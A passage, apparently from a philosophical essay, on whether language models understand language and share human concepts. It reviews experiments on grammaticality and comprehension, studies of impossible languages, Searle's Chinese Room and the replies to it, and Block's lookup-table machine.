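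Language and reasoning are also harder to test separately in models than in people. Doctors can use a chessboard to test the reasoning of a patient with aphasia, but researchers have usually tested a model's reasoning by giving it text. Van Dijk argues that a mistake could therefore come from the wording or from the reasoning. Images and tools may help, though their instructions are normally still in words.

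### Asking models about grammar

The experiments on grammar began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), in which Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked about each of 80 sentences ten times. The sentences covered eight features of grammar, and half were ungrammatical. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

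The three models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". davinci3 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time. A system that always said "yes" would score 50% without knowing any grammar, because it would be right about every grammatical sentence and no others. None of the models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also changed their answers more often than the 80 people who judged the same sentences, at least on the ungrammatical ones.

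The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They later tested GPT-4 on half of the features, in September 2023, and reported the results in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024). GPT-4 scored 80.3% and people 76.1%. It did better than people on grammatical sentences, at 93.5%, and worse on ungrammatical ones, at about 67% (inferred from its overall score). It still changed its answers slightly more often than people did. Dentella and colleagues thought that making models larger was unlikely to be enough to remove the remaining differences. They also noted that the sentences were already online and might have been in GPT-4's training data.

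### Measuring probabilities instead

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests both a model's grammatical competence and its ability to interpret and apply the term "grammatically correct". Many people who speak well could not explain why a sentence is wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore measured which sentences the models assigned higher probability, instead of asking the models for judgements.

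The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in turn:

P(sentence) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

Hu and colleagues turned each sentence from the original experiment into a minimal pair by writing a second sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

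A grammatical sentence should be compared with an ungrammatical version of itself, because an ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than an unrelated grammatical one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with sentences about the moon. Suppose 10,000 writers mean to write "The moon emerges" and 10 mean to write "The moons emerge", and that one writer in a hundred leaves off the "s" of "emerges". "The moon emerge" will then appear about 100 times, ten times as often as "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids this problem, since both express the same message.

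By this measure, the models got nearly everything right. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, like the one about the patient and the nurse. People also did no better than chance on these, at 47.1%. The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with a correlation of about 0.7 in absolute value for both davinci models.

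Hu and colleagues also found that the original experiment had required people to press one of two keys but let models respond with any text. When models were given the same instruction as people, to respond with C or N, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2.

| Method | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about one sentence, any form of answer | davinci2, davinci3, ChatGPT | 57.2% correct, mostly "yes" |
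| Ask about one sentence, answer C or N | davinci2, davinci3 | Near chance |
| Ask about one sentence, answer C or N | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Better than people |
| Compare probabilities within minimal pairs | davinci2, davinci3 | Nearly all correct, except nested clauses |

The results for the davinci models show most clearly that the choice of measure produced the disagreement. When asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, these models did barely better than chance, but they gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in nearly every pair. Hu and Levy (2023) had already found the same general pattern in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They concluded that a model's wrong answers to such questions cannot prove that it lacks a particular piece of grammatical knowledge. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise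 says that the negative results need strong qualification.

Some of the disagreement was about which test sentences should count as grammatical. The original researchers had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. They had also marked sentences as ungrammatical for using "themselves" to refer to one person, which many English speakers now do. A model that accepts such sentences may have learned how people speak.

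Dentella and colleagues replied that a probability is only a number, and that people, not the model, interpret a low one as "ungrammatical". They also see a paradox in calling models human-like while rejecting a test that works for humans. But methods can differ as long as they test the same ability, and psychologists use different methods even among humans. They find out what babies know about language by measuring how long the babies look or listen, because babies cannot answer questions.

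However, the two measures tested slightly different abilities. Choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one alone, so the models' near-perfect scores do not show that they knew more grammar than the participants. The probabilities show that the davinci models had learned regularities that favour grammatical English, but judging by their answers, the models could not reliably use what they had learned to pick out mistakes, which a literate adult can usually do.

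Researchers can also look for knowledge of grammar inside a model. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this knowledge from information about how probable a sentence is. Researchers train a simple detector on the model's internal states for improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A detector that learned only probability should then fail on new sentences. A successful detector would still not show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

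### Testing comprehension

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) responded to the objection that judging grammar is a special skill by asking questions about what a text said. One of their 40 items stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The sentences used common verbs, names instead of pronouns, and no negation. Seven models, most of them tested in December 2023, answered every question three times freely and three times with an instruction to use one word. For comparison, 400 people each answered half of the questions.

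As a group, the models did no better than chance, but their accuracy varied widely. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Bard did worse than chance. People were mostly right and seldom changed their answers. The models did better when told to answer in one word, but this instruction made no clear difference to people.

Some of the models' mistakes were strange. In one text, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. When asked whether Franck had been read to, Google's Gemini answered that it could not be sure without more information, such as what John was reading. Other items were less clear-cut. After "Donna was kissed by Molly", the researchers counted "no" as the right answer to whether Molly was kissed, but they acknowledge that some people think of kissing as mutual.

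To show that even GPT-4 fell short, the researchers compared it with the 51 people who made no mistakes. GPT-4 could not have beaten a group chosen for its perfect scores, and the other 349 people also made mistakes. The wide gap between models is better evidence against the weaker models than against language models in general.

The experiment also avoids some of the trouble over probabilities, since people use chatbots to answer questions, so it is fair evidence that several 2023 models often lost track of who did what to whom in two short sentences. The researchers go further and suggest that models lack an operation for combining meanings. A model without one might still get many answers right by luck or because the wording was familiar, but it is hard to see how GPT-4 could have reached 83% on these items without some way of using word order and the difference between "deceived" and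 "was deceived by".

### Impossible languages

Chomsky has a different objection, which would apply even if a model's English were perfect. He thinks children could not naturally learn a language whose rules ignore how words group into phrases. For example, no known language forms a negative by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence, though the rule is simple to state. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, Chomsky argued that programs like ChatGPT can learn such impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, we can learn little from these programs about why human languages have the rules they do.

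The linguist Andrea Moro and others had looked for this limit in the brain. In a study published in 2003, German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some invented rules that depended on counting words. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language, increased as they learned the real rules but did not increase in this way for the invented ones. This suggests that people learn the invented rules more as they would learn a puzzle.

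An early test on neural networks supported Chomsky. Dentella and colleagues report that in 2020 Mitchell and Bowers retrained a network on English text they had altered in three ways to give it unnatural structure. The network learned which verbs go with which nouns in all three versions.

In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch, some on ordinary English and others on altered versions of it. In some versions, the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence or reversed part of it. In others, they moved the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural four words further on. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions and had the most trouble when the word order was random, whereas Chomsky's argument requires them to learn every language equally well.

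The linguist Tim Hunter replied that the comparison most relevant to Chomsky was unfair because the natural version put the ending right next to the verb, which made its rule simpler as well as more natural. A better test would compare a rule that counts words with one that depends on phrases. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the experiments to 12 languages. Their model mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but it learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. As long as the words of a phrase stayed together, it also showed no preference for word orders found in real languages over those found in none.

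These models seem to prefer human-like languages somewhat, but less strongly than Chomsky thinks children do. The experiments used small models because researchers had to train a new one for each language, so the results may not predict what a much larger model would do. In any case, the argument concerns what models can teach us about human learning, not whether they know a language, since someone who could learn Martian as easily as English might still know English perfectly well.

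### Results for newer models

The near-chance scores for grammar were out of date by the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was about as accurate as people. People also don't seem able to identify models by their grammar in conversation. In the Finnish Turing test of May 2026, judges could not reliably tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person.

More recent evidence points to a gap between what a sentence literally says and what a speaker uses it to convey. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with 313 people in October and November 2025. They used two kinds of "if" sentence in four languages:

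- Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." He has not mowed it. Did he get the money? People usually say no, because they take Mary to mean "only if".
- Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." He is not hungry. Is there pizza? The answer the researchers expected is yes, because the pizza does not depend on John's appetite.

People gave the expected answer to more than 88% of questions like the one about Paul and 57% of questions like the one about the pizza. Models did as well as people when the text said that John was hungry or that Paul had mown the lawn, but much worse otherwise. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the rule of logic that an "if" sentence implies nothing about what happens when the condition is false. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer 97% of the time in cases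 like Paul's and 17% of the time in cases like the pizza.

Most of the models in the study applied one reading of "if" throughout, whereas people adjusted theirs to the sentence. The scores are not a reliable measure of comprehension, however. The question about the lawn began "Based on what Mary says", and Mary has not said what happens if Paul leaves the lawn alone. The researchers would have marked a model wrong for answering that one cannot tell, although that answer is logically correct. People also disagreed with one another about the pizza example. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may adjust better.

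### What a language failure shows about a concept

Suppose a model reads "Donna was kissed by Molly" and says that Donna kissed Molly. It may have an odd concept of kissing, or it may have misread the passive. Ana can find out by changing one thing at a time. If the mistake disappears when she writes "Molly kissed Donna", the concept of kissing probably didn't cause it. If the model makes the same mistake with "hugged by" and "deceived by", the problem is probably the passive. The mistake would be good evidence about the model's concept of kissing only if it kept occurring with the word "kiss" in different constructions.

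Bad grammar is even weaker evidence. A new speaker of English who says "tomato are red" has told Ana something true about tomatoes, and his mistake gives her no reason to think he means something else by "red".

Words such as "if", "not" and "every" are different, because much of their meaning is what they contribute to a sentence. If a model regularly drew the wrong conclusions from "every", Ana would have reason to doubt that it shared the concept. The results about "if" are less worrying, since the models' answers matched people's whenever the condition was true and differed mainly over what a speaker leaves unsaid.

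If a model often misunderstood simple questions, that would affect her evidence about every concept, including red. She would learn little from its wrong answers about limes and cherries, and would have to rely more on tests that need fewer words, such as asking it to sort photographs.

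## Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher, thought that a program could answer every question perfectly and still understand nothing. If he was right, a model could pass all of Ana's tests without having any concepts.

### The man in the room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could say that he had not eaten the hamburger, although the story did not mention this, because it had a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a program's work by hand:

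1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for connecting it with the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program. He knows none of this.
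5. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands.

Searle concluded that he would not understand a word of the stories, even though he would have everything a computer gets from running the program. He inferred that a computer would not understand them just by running the program either. He was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

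Searle also meant the example to show that behavioural evidence is not enough to establish understanding. To someone outside the room, the answers in Chinese and English are equally good, but Searle understands only the English ones. He therefore rejected the Turing test, and he would have rejected any other test based only on a system's inputs and outputs.

### The premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

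1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have content. A thought about a tomato is about a tomato.
3. Form is not enough for content. Handling symbols correctly does not by itself give them a meaning.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

The room is supposed to establish the premise that form is not enough for content. But Searle also called this premise a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. In the 1990 article he defended it by imagining that the man gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window treats them as stock-market predictions. Nothing about the symbols makes one interpretation right. Putnam's exchange of tomatoes and limes works in a similar way.

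The premise is convincing for symbols considered on their own, but a computer running a program is a physical machine whose states cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This reasoning fails because following a recipe uses flour and an oven.

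Searle answered that defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the physical machine, since they say it doesn't matter what the machine is made of. But they can appeal to the causal pattern that every machine running the program must share. Defenders and critics of conceptual role semantics disagree about whether such a pattern can give states content, so the premise is not a logical truth in the sense that Searle needs.

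### The systems reply

Many critics accept that the man does not understand Chinese but say that the whole system does. This system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. In *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, Harnad (2005) defends the same inference, that if Searle does not understand Chinese by following the rules, neither does a computer.

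The inference is unsafe because part of a person can do something the person cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain may solve difficult equations to guide the hand, although most cricketers could not solve them.

The philosopher David Cole adds that the room would have to answer personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or depend on his memories and opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind that the running program has created, not Searle. Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply.

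Searle considered whether one man could contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle also said that if having a program between input and output were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. His critics have an obvious reason to treat the two cases differently, since stomachs do not answer questions about stories.

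Searle's stronger objection was that his critics had no independent reason to say that the system understands. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that defenders of the systems reply cannot say where the understanding is or how to measure it. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system lacks understanding, but it gives us no reason to think the system understands.

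### The robot reply

Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room could not know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms, but he does not know this. To him they are just more symbols he does not understand.

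The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that other kinds might be right. Searle's answer also relies on what the man knows, which is the same weakness as in his answer to the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while Searle followed his rules, we would not hold him responsible for the damage. It seems equally odd to treat his ignorance as the robot's.

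But Searle was right that anyone who gives this reply has accepted that the program alone is not enough for understanding, since they think the computer also needs a camera and arms. He therefore wins the argument against strong AI as he defined it. This matters less to Ana, who wants to know whether a particular system, with whatever images and tools it has, shares her concepts.

### The brain-simulator reply

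If the program copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she read a story, it would seem strange to say that she understood the story but the computer did not.

Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out in Chinese, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood the language. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause thoughts, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

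The comparison with rain does not settle much, because a copy made of different material is sometimes as good as the original. An artificial heart, for example, really pumps blood. Chalmers suggests that copying a system's organisation is enough to reproduce any property that depends only on that organisation. We would need to know whether understanding is more like pumping or more like being wet, and the water-pipe example does not show which.

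In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a difficulty for Searle by imagining that surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. On Searle's view, she would presumably go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it, and neither she nor her friends would ever remark on the change. Searle could accept this, but he would then need to explain which property of brain cells had been lost. He said only that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that finding out which materials have them is an empirical question. Nobody can look for these powers in a machine without knowing what they are. I think his critics claim too much when they say the simulation would certainly understand, but he gives no good reason to say that it would not.

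### The other-minds reply

Our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is how they behave. Some of Searle's critics say that if a computer behaves the same way, we should credit it with understanding too.

Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He was right to insist on this distinction between the constitutive claim and the evidential one, because behaviour can be our evidence for understanding without being what understanding is.

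But Searle still needed a reason to treat the same evidence differently in the two cases. He said that we credit dogs with minds because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we should change our minds if we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. That discovery counts against the robot only if programs cannot produce understanding, which the Chinese Room was supposed to show.

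### What the room is missing

Given the argument from public evidence, we can ask what a Chinese speaker has that the room lacks. Part of the answer is that the room in the original version only exchanges text, so it cannot pick out a hamburger or tell a burned one from a good one. Ana could discover this without knowing anything about the man's experience.

The robot version removes that difference. Suppose the robot draws the same inferences as a Chinese speaker, judges the same things similar, picks out the same objects and accepts correction the same way. Searle would say it still understands nothing. If he means that its mechanism differs from a brain's, engineers can examine the difference, and he has to explain why it matters to meaning. If he means that the robot has no experience of understanding, he may be right, but people do not use that experience to establish that they share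 a meaning.

Searle's answer was that he knows from his own case, since it seemed to him "quite obvious" that he would not understand the stories. But other people could also find this out by asking him in English what the story was about, or which symbol meant "hamburger". He would have no idea. The man fails these tests, while the system that produces the Chinese answers passes the tests in Chinese, so he is not an example of someone who passes every public test without understanding. The example separates behaviour from understanding only if we treat the Chinese answers as the man's own.

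### Whether the man's report is evidence about the system

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Larry Hauser doubts even that the man can be sure he doesn't understand Chinese. People normally know whether they understand a language, but it does not follow that they always know. This objection seems weak, since the man's inability to explain the stories supports his claim that he doesn't understand Chinese.

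The man's report is more doubtful as evidence about the whole system. When Ben says that he does not understand Finnish, Ana believes him because he would notice if he did. But if the program had created a second mind that understood Chinese, the man would still see only squiggles and say that he understood nothing. By Bayes' theorem, a report that he would make whether or not the system understands Chinese does not change the probability that it does.

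The same problem affects what the system says about its own understanding. If someone asked it in Chinese whether it understood the question, it would presumably say yes, but a program that imitates a speaker would say yes whether or not it understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words, then said that it lacked genuine comprehension when asked about Searle's argument. Human writing contains many examples of both answers, so neither is much use as evidence.

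A system's report about its internal state is better evidence of that state if the report depends on it. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, cites evidence that some language models' reports about the concepts they are processing depend on their internal states. Ana could learn something about how a model works from such reports, but they would not show that the model has any experience.

### Two charges against programs

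The room supports the claim that behaviour does not prove understanding. Other evidence supports it too, including the models that defined concepts correctly and then misused them. But it does not follow that no program could ever produce understanding, because a system might understand even if its behaviour cannot prove it.

The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew a similar distinction in 2002. They accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they denied that he had refuted the claim that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they thought some existing programs already met those criteria.

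Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, but something that runs a program could still understand. Similarly, having a brain is not enough for understanding Chinese, yet some creatures with brains understand it. Searle said that brains can themselves be described as running programs, and that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He left open whether people might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips. To conclude that a language model understands nothing, a critic has to add the premise that the model has nothing relevant besides its program, which is a claim about the model that the thought experiment cannot establish.

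### Searle's link between content and consciousness

In later work, Searle connected understanding with consciousness. He distinguished the original content of thoughts from the derived content of words, which mean something only because people interpret them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation of his view, a state can have original content only if it is at least potentially conscious. A sleeping person's belief that tomatoes are red still counts, because the person could become conscious of it. By 2010 Searle described the room as showing that running a program is not enough for consciousness. The 1980 argument did not directly support this, since it was about understanding stories.

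If Searle was right about consciousness, a language model that could not be conscious would have no concepts of its own. Its sentences would have meaning only as the sentences in a book do. People could still learn from them, but a perfect match with Ana's relations and behaviour would not show that the model meant anything by "red". The match would matter only as evidence that the model was conscious, and any evidence of consciousness would have to be public too.

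The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that Searle confused having a meaning with being conscious of having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is about Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows someone else. Searle could rightly reply that a photograph does not understand anything, but the example suggests that an object can be about a particular person because of its connection with the world, without anyone consciously interpreting it that way.

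In another example, someone is asked "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers "12", but consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14. If this happened every time, and he always went on to use the right numbers, it would be natural to say that he understood the questions and had strange experiences. Searle's supporters would probably deny that he understood them. The case is so odd that intuitions about it should not count for much.

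Some critics also argue that natural selection works on what animals do, so it could not have favoured conscious understanding if such understanding makes no difference to behaviour. This is a puzzle for Searle but does not refute him, because animals have many features that evolved as by-products of something useful, and consciousness might be a by-product of the way a brain produces intelligent behaviour.

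None of these objections proves that content can exist without consciousness. But Searle needs a separate argument that content requires consciousness, because someone can accept everything he said about the man and the rule book and still reject that claim.

### A trained network in place of the rule book

Programs like Schank's followed rules that people had written. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that a neural network does not look up rules in this way, because its weights determine how it processes an input. A network that sorts cats from dogs may behave as if it followed the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but its behavior may fit a rule about the shape of the pupils equally well. Researchers have to investigate which description is right.

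Training can also give a network structure that nobody designed. Kim describes a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it no picture of the board and no coordinates, but its internal states came to mirror the layout of the eight-by-eight board. In another experiment that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on the kind of addition we do on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. The network developed its own method, based on waves.

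Kim argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive mainly because we picture a man turning the pages of a fixed book, in which the symbol for "mountain" has no systematic relation to the symbol for "river". Words in a language model have such relations. Kim claims only that the picture no longer describes these models, not that they understand.

Comparing the room to a look-up table was never quite right, even for ordinary programs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the man in the room as using such a table, but Searle allowed him any program. A list of answers would not be enough anyway. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that someone could ask the room in Chinese to multiply any two numbers, so the rule book would have to contain general methods of calculation.

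By 1990 Searle had answered the case of neural networks by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network. None of them understands Chinese, and one man could calculate alone, step by step, anything they calculate together. Given a language model's weights and enough paper, a man could likewise work out each token by arithmetic without knowing what any of them meant. The argument doesn't depend on where the rules came from, and in any case developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it.

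The difference does matter to Searle's explanation of why computers seem to understand. He said that any meaning their symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Schank's team knew what its rules about restaurants meant, but the developers of a language model may know no Chinese, and they cannot work out what its Chinese means by inspecting the weights. Searle could say instead that the meaning is in the minds of the people who wrote the training text, but he would then need to explain how the model gives suitable answers to questions that none of them considered.

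The arithmetic also shows that our intuitions about the room may be unreliable. If a network has 100 billion weights and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per token, the man, doing one step a second, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to someone who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that slowing down the calculations misleads us in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that slowness does not rule out thought. This seems right, since aliens who thought much faster than we do would be wrong to conclude from our slowness that we understand nothing. But if speed is irrelevant, the image of a man working slowly through a rule book should not persuade us that the room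 lacks understanding.

Recent authors use the room for different purposes. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents it, along with Harnad's dictionary and the octopus, as part of the classic case against understanding in language models. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses it to show the limits of symbol manipulation, without denying that machines could have intelligence comparable to ours. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that Searle's phrase "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of 1980 programs but not of today's language models.

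Searle would probably have answered this as he answered the Churchlands in 1990, by pointing out that a man could do the arithmetic without understanding the language. But the man's lack of understanding is no better as evidence about a network than it was about the room. To decide whether the vectors mean anything, we have to look at how they relate to one another, what they cause the model to do and how they connect with the world.

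## How much understanding the evidence supports attributing

Ana can question a model, watch what it does with tomatoes and ask engineers to examine its vectors. She still has to decide how much understanding to attribute to it, and people who accept the same evidence reach very different conclusions. They disagree about how much behaviour can establish and what understanding is.

### Block's machine

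Ned Block, whose account of conceptual role came up earlier, also described a machine that would talk as sensibly as a person without any intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined building it as follows:

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
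3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. The judge types something else. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in this way.

Ana could ask this machine whether red is closer to orange or to blue, and it would answer as well as Ben would. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it says. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge how well the man plays chess from the brilliant moves he copies.

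Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them up, don't count as intelligent. But he doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked on different principles.

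### The size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself considers a conversation of 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He estimated that speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. The longest conversation that a table can cover, in seconds, is then

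t = log₂(S) / 16.7

where S is the table's storage in bits. Each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A machine as big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space far smaller than an atomic nucleus), could last about 37 seconds. But its signals could not cross the universe in time to answer, and allowing for the speed of light reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six.

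The same formula applies to a language model. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 trillion bits, enough for a complete table of conversations about eight words long. A model that can discuss red limes for ten minutes must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It could still combine memorised fragments with shortcuts, and Block suggests a similar hybrid of a smaller table and a few tricks.

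Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right, but it barely reduces the value of behaviour as evidence. Behaviour that an unintelligent machine could conceivably produce does not entail intelligence, but it can still be strong evidence of intelligence if no such machine could actually exist. Shieber argues along these lines that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions that critics say intelligence requires.

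### Whether internal processing counts as public evidence

Block's machine shows that a tester sometimes needs to know how a system produces its answers. The machine's answers would match Ben's in both relations and behaviour, and only its internal workings would distinguish it from him. The example is still compatible with the claim that people can test for shared meaning only through relations and behaviour, because an engineer could open the machine and show Ana the table. That makes the table part of the public evidence, as mechanisms are on Shanahan's view.

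The example also matters for the constitutive claim. Someone who thinks that meaning consists entirely in observable behaviour has to say that the machine means what Ana means by "red". Block argues that programmers could in principle extend the table to everything a robot senses and does, so the same holds even if the test includes handling tomatoes. A defender of conceptual role can deny that the machine means what Ana means, because only a representation that a system uses can have a conceptual role, and the machine has no such representation of red, only a vast number of separate conversations in which the word appears.

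We rely on assumptions about internal processing when we test people, too. When a child passes a psychological test, we assume that her brain is doing something similar to what an adult's does, as Grzankowski points out in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024). Evolutionary biology and studies of the brain support this assumption. Without comparable support, the same score from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding.

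Testers can sometimes learn about a process from behaviour alone. Grzankowski recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers, and with different questioners. He did well only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. The investigators worked this out by changing the conditions until doing arithmetic and reading cues would produce different results.

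### Explanation, representation and usefulness

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and concepts if attributing them best explains its behaviour. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In van Dijk's example, we see someone running towards a bus stop, suppose that she wants to catch the bus, and can then predict that she will wave to the driver without knowing anything about her neurons. Davidson's principle of charity and Lewis's requirement of reasonableness are ways of choosing the best interpretation.

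On this view, Ana may attribute the concept of red to a model if doing so explains its answers better than any rival explanation, such as the model having learned the usual phrases about red. Attributing beliefs and desires requires more. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether models' outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that the models pursue goals. They find that the way models play games suggests this but doesn't settle it.

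Representationalists require internal states of the right kind as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from different theories of what makes a state represent something:

- It carries information about the thing. A state for red should differ according to whether the model is processing something about red or about green.
- It helps to cause what the system does.
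- It takes part in recognisable reasoning, such as inferring that a red thing is coloured.
- It belongs to a structure that mirrors what the system represents, as distances between colour vectors might mirror the similarities between colours.
- It came to carry its information through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five conditions. However, much of their evidence comes from different models and subjects. For example, they support one condition with a network trained on a board game and another with studies of colour words. Showing that one model's state for red meets every condition would be more convincing. They also think that having beliefs and desires requires a disposition to act, so satisfying the conditions would not be enough for a full psychology.

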